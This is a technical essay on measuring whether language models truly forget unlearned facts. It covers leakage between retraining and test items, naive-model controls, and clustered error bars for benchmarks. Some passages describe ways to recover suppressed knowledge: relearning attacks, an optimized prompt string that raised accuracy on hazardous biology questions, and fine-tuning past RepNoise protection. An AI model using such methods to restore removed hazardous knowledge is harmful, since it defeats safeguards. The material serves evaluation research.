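Sometimes two facts together imply a third. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented family in which Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Xavier's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that learns both facts from T can work out that Camila's child is Wyatt. Splitting by entity doesn't reliably keep facts like this out of V. A tester who groups items by the person they ask about will put a question about Wyatt's mother under Wyatt and the two facts that answer it under Camila and Xavier, so the question can end up in V while the facts are in T.

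A program can find such deductions if someone writes down the rules. Wu and colleagues write a fact as a triple, such as (Camila, husband, Xavier), and a rule as a pattern:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that can be derived from K by applying the rules any number of times. To compute it, the program applies every rule, adds the new facts, and repeats until no new facts appear. Suppose T also contains the fact that Nora Ross's brother is Wyatt. The first round adds that Camila's child is Wyatt. The second round uses this result and a rule that siblings have the same parents to add that Camila's child is Nora. This conclusion depends on three facts from T, so comparing items in pairs would miss it.

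The closure also gives a test for leakage. Let K be what the model still knows apart from T and V. An item v in V leaks if

v ∈ Ω(K ∪ T, R) and v ∉ Ω(K, R)

that is, if its answer follows with the help of T but not without it. If the answer already follows from K alone, T isn't to blame, but the item is still unsuitable because the model can infer the answer without having stored it.

Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 deduction rules. To measure whether a model could still deduce a forgotten fact, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of it. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, which suggests that most facts followed from others in several ways. They tried four unlearning methods on four models. The methods removed the target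 fact but either left enough other facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

The closure is reliable only if the rules are correct and complete. The rule about Camila's husband fails if Xavier had Wyatt with someone else. One of the 48 rules makes a man the child of his wife's parents, so a tester who used it would join items that don't help answer each other. Missing rules are worse for a probe set, because the program then accepts items that leak information.

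### Searching for the facts that support an answer

Nobody can list all the rules for real facts. Later methods represent facts as a knowledge graph, in which people, places and things are points and each fact links two of them. These methods search the graph for connections and have a language model judge whether they support the answer. A hop is one step along a link.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, unlearned 200 facts that each of two language models had learned. To find related facts, they used YAGO3-10, a graph of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They asked each model after unlearning about possible links leading from the subject of the unlearned fact to its object in at most three hops, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well someone could infer the unlearned fact from these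 links alone.

They scored each unlearning method by how much it reduced this rating. In most cases the score was at least 20% lower than when they counted only the model's direct knowledge of the fact, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages are calculated from very small scores. One method had hardly worked to begin with, and its score fell from 0.037 to −0.003, a drop of 108%.

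The links also vary in strength. In one case, a model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These two statements make the forgotten fact a good guess but don't prove it, since the company could own a building that another firm designed. The guess would probably be right in a four-choice item, so a tester should treat such a connection as a leak.

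*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to choose which facts a model should unlearn. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from their having the same parents. The method searches the model's outputs for paths of inference like this, and adds names found in its internal activity. It uses a language model to discard paths that don't support the target fact. It then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining path. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

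They compared three choices of what to unlearn. The table gives their results for NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The middle column shows, from 0 to 1, how much the supporting paths weakened, and the last column shows the share of questions about nearby facts whose answers stayed the same.

| Model and facts unlearned | Weakening of supporting paths | Nearby answers unchanged |
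|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4: targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4: targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4: targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |
| Qwen3.5: targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5: targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5: targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |

The minimum cut scores higher partly because the score measures the facts that this choice targets. For a probe set, the number of paths the search found is more useful. The search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets in Gemma 4 and 96% in Qwen3.5. But for Gemma 4 it found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a graph built from the books found 2,794. One missed path is enough to leak an answer, so a split based on this search isn't necessarily safe, even though the search found a path for nearly every target.

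A tester can also choose items that have no such paths between them. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) paired each fact to forget with a fact to retain whose answer was more than three hops away and whose relation was of a different kind. If the fact to forget was that someone won an award, for example, the fact to retain could be the person's birthplace but not where the award was given. The researchers then searched up to three hops for any remaining path.

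Their results also suggest how often knowledge survives in another form. On a scale where 1 means fully forgotten, Llama 3 after NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on multi-hop questions and 0.21 on questions that reversed the fact.

### Reversed facts in FB15k

Knowledge graph researchers encountered reversed facts years earlier. In link prediction, a program learns from some of the links in a graph and predicts the rest. FB15k, once a standard benchmark, has 592,213 links between about 15,000 entities from the public database Freebase. Many of these links form reversed pairs, such as one link from a film to its director and another from the director to the film. A random split often put one link of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

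*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) found that 70.3% of the test links in FB15k had their reverse in the training set. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) cites an earlier figure of 81% from Toutanova and Chen, who probably counted reversals differently. The 2017 paper also describes a simple program that finds pairs of relations that reverse each other and answers each test question by looking up the reversed link. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), this program matched the best methods of the time on FB15k. A model could therefore score well on the benchmark without learning much about the graph.

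Toutanova and Chen replaced FB15k with FB15k-237. According to *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), they took the 401 most frequent relations and removed redundant and reversed ones, leaving 237. They also made sure that no two entities directly linked in the training set were directly linked in the test set. FB15k-237 has 310,116 links, about half as many as FB15k.

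This removes reversals but leaves longer deductions. The test set could still link Camila and Wyatt if the training set connects them only through Xavier. For link prediction this is desirable, because working out such links is the skill the benchmark measures. In a test of what information a model already contained, the same deduction would be leakage, so a split made for link prediction may not suit RTT.

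### Splitting along connected components

Once the tester knows which items depend on each other, the tester can group them with the same kind of graph used for embedding clusters, except that a line joins two items if one helps answer the other. If an answer needs several facts, lines join its item to the items for all of those facts. The items on Camila's husband, Xavier's child and Wyatt's mother then form one connected component. An item on Xavier's birthplace stays separate because none of the other three helps answer it.

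Splitting along components works only while they stay small. If lines fall at random and each item has c of them on average, the share S of items in the largest component of a big set is approximately the solution of

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S stays close to zero up to one line per item, then rises to 58% at 1.5 lines, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3. Real dependencies cluster within topics, which delays this rise somewhat, but a few general facts can join many clusters.

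Joining all items that mention the same entity usually goes far past this point. According to *R-GCN* (2022), entities in FB15k-237 have 37.5 links on average, and one has 7,614. That entity alone would put thousands of facts in one group, and the entities it links to would add their own. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) built graphs linking names that occur together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles on US senators. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, an average of 55 per entity, and the senators' graph has an average of 69.

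If one component contains 85% of the items, the tester can put it all in T and use the rest for V. V then holds at most 15% of the set and, as after aggressive filtering, consists of unusually isolated facts. It is better to check first whether the joined items help answer each other. Two items that both mention Spain seldom do, and joining items only when one answer supports the other removes most of the lines.

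If the component is still too large, the tester can delete the items that connect its parts. For example, if three items connect two clusters of 60, the tester can delete those three and put one cluster in T and the other in V. A minimum cut finds such items, but the tester has to require that both sides stay large, because the smallest cut often separates a single item from the rest.

### When T and V are too far apart

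Separating the groups more widely makes a low score on V harder to interpret. RTT can recover hidden facts only if training on T undoes whatever hides the facts in V. This is plausible when T and V are both random samples of historical dates. When T is chemistry and V is business, unlearning may have hidden the two subjects in different ways, so training on T may leave the facts in V hidden. The score on V would then be as low as if the facts were gone.

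Qian and colleagues found some evidence for this in a simple classifier that learned to recognize clusters of points on a plane. They made it unlearn two sets of clusters, then retrained it on one set. When they had assigned clusters to the sets at random, accuracy on the other set returned to 93%. When each set occupied its own region, accuracy recovered much less. But retraining on a cluster also teaches the classifier about the points around it, so with random assignment, some of the 93% may have been leakage. The result therefore doesn't establish that the facts stayed hidden in the classifier.

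Their results on WMDP are closer to the case that matters. They applied layered unlearning to four folds and retrained the model on questions from the last one. Accuracy on the first fold was exactly chance, 25%. When they retrained on ordinary text for the second fold instead, accuracy on the first reached 51%. Unless that text taught the model the answers, the information in the first fold was still in the weights, and the 25% did not show that it had been removed.

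The objection applies only to low scores. If training on chemistry restores business facts, those facts must have been in the weights, unless leakage or test-taking habits explain the result. High recovery is better evidence when the groups are far apart, because T then contains less information about V. Deeb and Roger found high recovery on MMLU, so at least for the methods they tested, retraining on some categories did restore facts from others.

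If scores are low, a tester can deliberately hide some facts and check whether retraining on some of them recovers the rest. Deeb and Roger did this with random birthdays, which they hid by locking the layers that stored them. In the corrected version of that experiment, RTT raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. But T and V both consisted of birthdays, so the result is only weak evidence that retraining on one subject recovers facts about another. A tester who splits by category could hide facts from all five forget categories in the same way, retrain on four and test on the fifth. If the hidden facts don't come back, a low score on that split can't show that an unlearning method removed anything. If they do, a low score after real unlearning is stronger evidence of removal, although the method might hide facts differently.

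Searching more widely for good training settings also helps. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method that makes fine-tuning on harmful material less effective by adding noise to the model's internal representation of it. They divided the material into parts with little shared information and tried more learning rates and more passes than usual. Fine-tuning with the best settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did.

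The groups should be no wider than the dependencies between items require. In Years, the item on Juan Carlos's accession has to stay with any item on Franco's death, but not with every event in Spain or every event of the 1970s. If the right width is unclear, the test is worth running with several splits of the same items, such as at random, by entity and by category. If recovery falls as the groups get wider, either the narrow splits leaked or training on T stopped carrying over in the wide ones. Giving a naive model the same training can help tell these apart, because it has no hidden facts to recover.

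## Checking for leftover leakage with a model that never learned the facts

Filters and careful splits reduce leakage but don't show how much remains. The direct way to measure it is to train a naive model on T and test it on V. If the model scores above chance, either T taught it something about V or about how the questions are built, or it could partly guess the answers before training.

Deeb and Roger's RTT requires that training on T not raise accuracy on V for a model that has learned neither. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which tests unlearned models in a similar way, assumes that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. A tester can check that assumption with a model that never learned the facts.

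Because the naive model trains on all of T, this control can detect leaks that depend on several items together, such as the one among the lighthouse keepers' shifts. It gives only a total for V, so the tester still has to find the items responsible.

### How to run the control

1. Take a model that never learned the facts in T or V and otherwise resembles the tested model as closely as possible. For invented facts, this is the same model before the tester taught it the facts.
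2. Measure its accuracy on V before any training.
3. Train it on T and measure it on V again, with the same question format, learning rates, number of passes and rule for choosing the best result as in the real test.
4. Go back to the model from step 1 and train it on a shuffled T, in which every question keeps its options but a randomly chosen option counts as correct.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other random seeds and other splits.

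Training too gently in step 3 can hide leakage, because a naive model has to learn the facts in T from scratch, while an unlearned model may need only a little training to give answers it still has. Deeb and Roger used six learning rates, each double the one before, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. If a naive model does best at the highest rate, the tester should try higher ones.

Training on the shuffled T gives a model the same practice with the format, but the answers carry no information. Suppose a naive model scores 30% on V before training, 45% after training on T and 32% after training on the shuffled T. Then 13 of the 15 points gained depend on the correct answers in T. If the model had also scored 45% after training on the shuffled T, practice with the format would explain the whole gain. Shuffled answers can also teach a model to ignore what it knows, which would push its score below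 30%, so both results need to be compared with the result of step 2.

Shuffling removes both the facts in T and any pattern that distinguishes correct options from wrong ones. A tester can check for such patterns alone by deleting the questions and training a model on the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-4B, trained this way, reached significant accuracy on held-out items from popular benchmarks. DeBERTa, a model with about 500 million weights, did similarly well on three of them. One of the three was MMLU, the source of one of Deeb and Roger's datasets, so a naive model would probably score above 25% on that dataset too.

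*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, flags those that at least two of three language models answer correctly without seeing the question. If the three models guessed independently, at least two would be right on about 16% of four-option items, so someone needs to read each flagged item before deleting it.

### The 31.2% result on Random Birthdays

Deeb and Roger ran the control on Random Birthdays, in which a program picked the names and years. They applied RTT to a model they had not taught the birthdays, and its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%. They conclude that the items share little information.

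Whether 31.2% differs from the chance level of 25% depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.25, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 157 items and 2.4 with 314, the number in two held-out parts. The result is therefore 1.8 standard errors above chance if it comes from one part, and 2.5 if it is an average over two, as in Deeb and Roger's usual procedure. A single round of guessing on 314 items would score that high less than 1% of the time.

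But 31.2% is the best of many measurements. In the usual procedure, Deeb and Roger take the best of six passes on each part, average the two parts, and then take the best of six learning rates. Suppose the model only guesses and all 72 measurements are independent. The best of six measurements is on average 1.27 standard errors above the mean, which gives 29.4% for each part. The average of two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so choosing the best of six averages adds about 2 points. Guessing would then produce 31.4% on average, slightly more than the 31.2% Deeb and Roger found.

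The real measurements are not independent, because a model gives mostly the same answers after its fifth pass as after its fourth. The expected score from guessing is therefore between 25% and 31.4%. The result is compatible with either no leakage or a leak of a few points.

A tester can calculate the score expected from luck without more training. The tester saves the naive model's answers after every pass, replaces the answer key for V with a random one, and finds the best score by the same rule. Repeating the last two steps a thousand times shows how high the best score tends to get by luck, taking into account the similarity between passes. The calculation is valid if every option in V was equally likely to be the right one.

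With invented facts, the tester can also enlarge V, because nobody has to teach a naive model the facts in it. A program can generate 10,000 extra birthdays for this control, which cuts the standard error to 0.4 points. This checks the program but not the items in the real test, so the tester still has to search those items for repeated names. The control would probably have missed the few repeated names in the first version of Random Birthdays, because they taught the model wrong years.

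### The multiple-choice version of TOFU

Feng and colleagues got a different result with TOFU's invented authors. They made a multiple-choice version with 2,000 items, ten for each of the 200 authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of those items. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known the authors, but its accuracy on held-out items still rose significantly.

Feng and colleagues plot the accuracies without printing the values. The axis is marked from 47.5% to 60%, so accuracy seems to have started a little below 50% and risen by more than ten points. If the items have four options, like the multiple-choice questions the researchers describe elsewhere, Phi-1.5 was already more than 20 points above chance before training on any of them. Feng and colleagues discuss only the rise, but the high starting point is at least as serious a problem in a probe set, because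 a model that has unlearned the facts can make the same guesses.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Feng and colleagues used one learning rate and five passes rather than reporting the best of many runs. If they tested on all the remaining items (at least 1,500), the standard error was at most about 1.3 points, ignoring any similarity between items.

They expected no rise because, they said, each item concerns distinct people. With ten items per author, that holds only if the split keeps each author's items together. If they drew the training items at random, about 37% of held-out items were about the same author as at least one training item when there were 100 training items, 61% when there were 200, and 93% when there were 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary leakage between items, for example from a question that mentions an author's books to one about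 their genre.

Other cues could have the same effect. TOFU's names often suggest a birthplace, which probably helps explain the high starting score, and training may teach a model to rely more on such hints. The correct options may also be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Practice with the format can help on guessable items, but it can't lift a model above chance on items that nobody can guess.

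Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU without separating these causes. Three more training runs would help:

| What the naive model trains on | What a remaining rise on V would show |
|---|---|
| Only items about authors who are not in V | Facts about the same author are not the whole cause |
| The same items with random answers | Practice with the format contributes |
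| The options without the questions, with V in the same form | Patterns in the options contribute |

The fix depends on what causes the leakage. Splitting by author would stop leakage between items about one person, but it would not remove a pattern in the answer options that gives away the correct one.

The naive score also depends on how the model has to answer. On TOFU, Yoon and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the author's exact full name. A hint that helps a model choose among four options is rarely enough for it to produce "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". A naive score therefore applies only to one combination of items, format and training, not to a dataset in general.

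Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found further signs that TOFU's answers can be guessed. They took a version of Phi-1.5 trained on 90% of TOFU's authors (180) and measured the improbability it assigned to the correct answers about the other 10%. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means certain, those answers scored about 0.5 to 2, while answers to new questions scored about 8. They call TOFU's facts "style-inferable". Some of the difference must come from wording, because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question and the model had learned to write that way in training.

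A model that has learned part of TOFU can still serve as a control, but for a narrower purpose. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) used a version of the language model Llama 3.2 trained on the same 90%, and retrained it on those authors in the same way as the unlearned models. The score was extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete when given the rest. The control's score barely changed, from 0.060 to 0.059, while the score of a model unlearned by deleting selected weights rose from 0.062 to 0.099.

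Because retraining alone didn't raise the control's score, the unlearned model had probably kept some of the facts. But the control had learned about the 180 authors before retraining, so its score of 0.060 already reflected anything they reveal about the other 20. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the two groups of authors are independent.

### Correcting a score for leakage

If a probe set leaks and the tester can't replace it, the naive score can take the place of the chance level. Let A be the tested model's accuracy on V after training on T, N the naive model's accuracy after the same training, and s the share of the facts in V that the tested model still holds. Suppose the tested model always answers correctly when it holds the fact, and otherwise does as well as the naive model. Then

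A = s + (1 − s)N

and solving for s gives

s = (A − N) ÷ (1 − N)

Suppose A is 70% and N is 55%. The tested model still holds (0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 33% of the facts. A tester who had no naive model and assumed N was 25% would get (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 60%, nearly twice as much.

The formula assumes that retained knowledge and leakage are independent across items. They may not be, since well-known facts might be both the easiest to guess and the hardest to unlearn. If the tested model retained only facts that the naive model gets wrong, s would be 70 − 55 = 15%. If it retained every fact that the naive model gets right, s would be 70%. The two scores alone don't determine where s falls in this range.

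Leakage also makes the estimate less precise. With 157 items and independent errors in A and N, the 33% estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 53%. The standard error would be about 5 points if chance were known to be 25%.

N also varies between naive models that should be equivalent. Yang and Yeung trained small models on invented facts and built reference models from the same training data without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt the reference models from independent runs, the scores for one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 on their logarithmic scale in a typical family of models, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Averages over many facts vary less, but averaging N over several runs is still better.

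Unlearning may also have damaged the tested model so that it learns less from T than the naive model does. The formula then underestimates s, and gives a negative value if A is below N. A negative value is worth reporting unchanged because it shows that the two models were not comparable.

### How much information a test may inject

Feng and colleagues conclude from experiments like the one on TOFU that existing unlearning evaluations are inconclusive. A test that puts new information into a model can't show whether a correct answer was already there. They recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information a tester may add, measured however the researchers choose. They themselves use the number of bits available to the tester and the rise in a naive model's accuracy during retraining.

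The two measures can differ widely. Deeb and Roger's T could hold the answers to V four times over, so a budget based on capacity would rule out RTT. But the 31.2% on Random Birthdays suggests that hardly any of the information in T was about V. If the naive model's wrong choices were spread evenly over the other options, it had about 0.014 bits of information per item, or 2 of the 314 bits in V, and part of that is luck.

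Counting capacity makes more sense when a tester searches for whatever raises the score, because the search can pack answers into the available space. Feng and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a copy of a small Llama model on the answers to WMDP's biology questions. Using seven of the questions, they searched for a string that worked well on the copy, then placed it before the questions given to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. However, that model was not naive, so the string may have brought out some knowledge it already had as well as adding some.

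When nobody has optimized the added text, its capacity to hold the answers is weak evidence that it supplied them. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on the same biology questions. After training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. By the capacity count, about 110 tokens could hold all the answers the model got right, and five examples can easily be longer than that. But five examples not chosen for that purpose are very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, and Feng and colleagues treat the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

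Deeb and Roger address the same worry by choosing items so that T, however large, contains almost nothing about V. Feng and colleagues object that evaluations usually assume this independence without testing it. Their objection applies to part of Deeb and Roger's work, because they ran the naive control only on Random Birthdays, while their main finding comes from three sets of real facts. But Feng and colleagues tested a version of TOFU that nobody had filtered for leakage and that Deeb and Roger did not use.

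Even with a leak as large as TOFU's, Deeb and Roger's conclusion that unlearning mostly hid the facts is fairly safe, though their exact recovery rates are less so. Suppose the original model scores 90%, the unlearned model recovers to 79% (a recovery rate of 88%), and a naive model would reach 60%. By the correction formula, the original model holds 75% of the facts and the unlearned one 48%, so nearly two thirds of the knowledge survived.

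### Substitutes for facts learned in pretraining

Deeb and Roger could not easily have run the control on their real facts, because any training set that covers much of the web includes text about Juan Carlos. To get a version of Llama 3 that never learned the facts, they would have had to repeat its pretraining without any text that reveals an answer.

A model trained only on old text is one substitute. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that they generally kept to their cutoff dates. It warns that failing to recall a later event means little unless the model can recall earlier ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) lists other models with early cutoffs, including Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900. It excludes a modern model fine-tuned on old text, which still retains what it learned in its original training.

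A model trained only on text up to 1913 would be naive about nearly every event in Years, but it would be a poor match for Llama 3. Its training text wouldn't explain who Franco was or what an arcade game is, so the model might fail to use clues in T that a modern model would use, and the naive score would be too low. Finance researchers train models with a new cutoff each year to keep later information out of their tests, and these models are a closer match. A tester could write items about events of 2024 and compare a version whose training text ends in 2023 with one whose text ends in 2025.

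Filtering the training data is another way to get a nearly naive model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, both with and without filters that remove documents on a chosen subject. One could apply unlearning and RTT to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control. Filters miss some documents, so step 2 is particularly important here. A filtered model also lacks background knowledge that would help it interpret T.

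The control model must be able to learn normally. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained on data with a subject's documents filtered out and also trained in a way that suppresses learning about that subject. To catch up with an unfiltered model, they needed more than twice as much text on the subject as models that had only the filtering. If such a model were the control, it would learn too little from T and make a leaky probe set look clean.

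Even a model trained on exactly the retain set has limits as a reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat it as a gold standard, partly because the retained data may contain information correlated with the forgotten data.

Yang and Yeung's work suggests keeping the tested model and changing the facts instead. They wrote extra invented facts that no model ever learned, and checked whether the facts a model was meant to forget were still more predictable to it after unlearning than these. The check correctly rejected models that had not undergone unlearning in all 45 cases, and accepted models that had never learned the facts in 44.

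In RTT, a tester could add items whose answers the tested model never knew, such as events after its training cutoff, then train the model on T and measure its accuracy on them. This would detect any benefit from the format or from patterns in the options, without a second model. It would miss leaks between particular facts, such as the dates of Franco's death and Juan Carlos's accession, unless the new items had similar links to T.

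## How many independent items a test really contains

Even when nobody retrains the model, related items make the error bar on the average score too small, though the average itself may be right. This happens because the usual formula for the standard error assumes that every item is independent evidence. Suppose a tester words each of 200 questions in five ways, which makes 1,000 items, and a model gets either all five versions of a question right or all five wrong. The tester then learns nothing new from four of the five versions. At an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 items, but the correct figure is 3.2, the same as for 200.

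### Clusters and the design effect

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. In most clusters the results are similar but not identical, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are:

ρ = variance between clusters ÷ (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

If a model does equally well on every cluster, ρ is 0. If it always gets a whole cluster right or a whole cluster wrong, ρ is 1. For clusters of m items each,

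design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average score. If a cluster has m independent scores, each with variance σ², their total has variance mσ². If every two scores in the cluster have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the total is then mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in brackets is the design effect.

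Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For 1,000 items in clusters of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the test is only as precise as one with about 333 independent items. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

Adding items to existing clusters soon stops helping much. With k clusters, the effective sample size can't exceed k ÷ ρ, which is 400 in this example. Doubling every cluster to ten items raises it only from 333 to 364, while adding 200 new clusters of five would raise it to 667. Repeated answers to one item are limited in the same way. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same language model carried only as much information as 1.07 to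 1.81 independent ratings.

Once the results are in, a tester can correct the error bar without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a formula from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. Suppose a test has 50 clusters of two items each, and a model gets both items right in 25 clusters and both wrong in the other 25. The ordinary standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points, so SE² is 0.0025. Each cluster contributes two products of 0.25, so the sum is 25, and dividing by 100² gives another 0.0025. The clustered standard error is therefore √0.005, or 7.1 points, the same as for 50 independent items.

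The correction can also shrink the error bar. A model that answers both twin questions about surgeons with the same name always gets exactly one right. The products are then negative, and the clustered standard error is zero because such a model scores 50% on any set of complete pairs.

Miller calculated both standard errors for real models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The effective sample size in the last column is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

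| Test | Items | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss of precision on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of one model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score in only 51% of draws.

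The estimate of ρ from fifteen other questions was 0.74. With this value, the design effect predicts a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times as large, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the draws of 100 used up much of the supply, which made them vary less. When Qiu accounted for the size of the supply, the predicted ratio was also 3.5.

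Items from one source aren't always so similar. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, with ρ only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation by about a quarter. It also made scores 3 to 4 points too low, because Qiu gave each eligible project the same chance of selection regardless of its size. The average is therefore unbiased only if the clusters have the right weights.

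### The 5,180 questions in DiagnosticIQ

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on faults in industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. A program generated its 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules, each of which gives the sensor readings that signal a fault and the possible causes to check. Of the questions, 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, about 44 for each rule. Questions from the same rule differ in the readings shown, the correct action and the wrong options.

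De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each item. When they treated all 5,180 questions as independent, the p-value was 0.15, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. When they instead treated each rule as one observation, comparing the models' accuracies on it, the p-value was 0.51.

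The gap hardly changed. The figures match those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are 0.8 points apart when every question counts equally and 0.9 points apart when every rule does. Dividing these gaps by the reported t-values of 1.43 and 0.66 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points with questions weighted equally and 1.3 points with rules weighted equally. A chess-style Elo ranking in the same paper seems to put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead, but its error bars come from resampling questions instead of rules. In the rule-level tests, no two of the four leading models differed significantly.

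De Silva and colleagues also report an average ρ of 0.896. With about 45 questions per rule, that gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, barely more than the number of rules. A design effect of 40 should make the intervals about 6 times (√40) wider than the ordinary ones, but the intervals they calculated directly from the rules were only 3.2 times wider. The formula gives an estimate, not a looser bound as they describe it, and with the right ρ it should come close to the direct result.

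The measured widening of 3.2 times is consistent with their other figures, which give estimates of 3.1 and 3.4. Across rules, a model's accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.222, or a variance of 0.049. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a single answer has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the average of 45 independent answers would have variance 0.1875 ÷ 45 = 0.0042. The observed variance is 11.8 times as large, a ratio called the design effect. Solving 1 + 44ρ = 11.8 gives ρ ≈ 0.25, and the intervals should be √11.8 = 3.4 times wider. At 62%, roughly the average accuracy over all the models, the same calculation gives ρ ≈ 0.19 and intervals 3.1 times wider.

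A ρ of 0.896 for single questions would require per-rule accuracy to have a standard deviation of about 0.41 when mean accuracy is 75%. Models would have to get nearly every rule entirely right or entirely wrong, but this happened in only 7.3% of rule–model pairs.

The higher figure probably comes from the formula in the paper's Appendix D, which divides the between-rule variance by the sum of the between-rule and within-rule variances. The appendix doesn't specify whether "within" refers to single answers or to a rule's average over its 45 questions. Using the average gives between 0.91 and 0.94 on these data, close to the reported 0.896. That number shows how reliably 45 questions measure a model's accuracy on one rule, and it doesn't belong in the design effect. The lower value of ρ is therefore correct, and the 5,180 questions carry as much information as about 500 independent ones. The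 p-value of 0.51 doesn't change because the rule-level test doesn't use ρ.

The error bar a tester needs depends on the claim. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, discusses programs that classify texts written by several people, and asks whether anyone will use them on texts by new people. Likewise, a company that will use only these 118 rules doesn't need to allow for differences between these rules and others. A tester who claims that one model is better at diagnosing equipment faults in general does need the wider error bar.

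A cluster correction can also matter for one pair of models and not for another. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the items of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, into its 14 subjects and compared models ranked next to each other. The median ρ for the differences between two models' scores was only 0.001, but with about 859 items per subject, even this nearly doubles the variance. Two of the nine pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, because one model's lead was concentrated in particular subjects. With only 14 clusters, these estimates are uncertain.

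### Prompt families in safety tests

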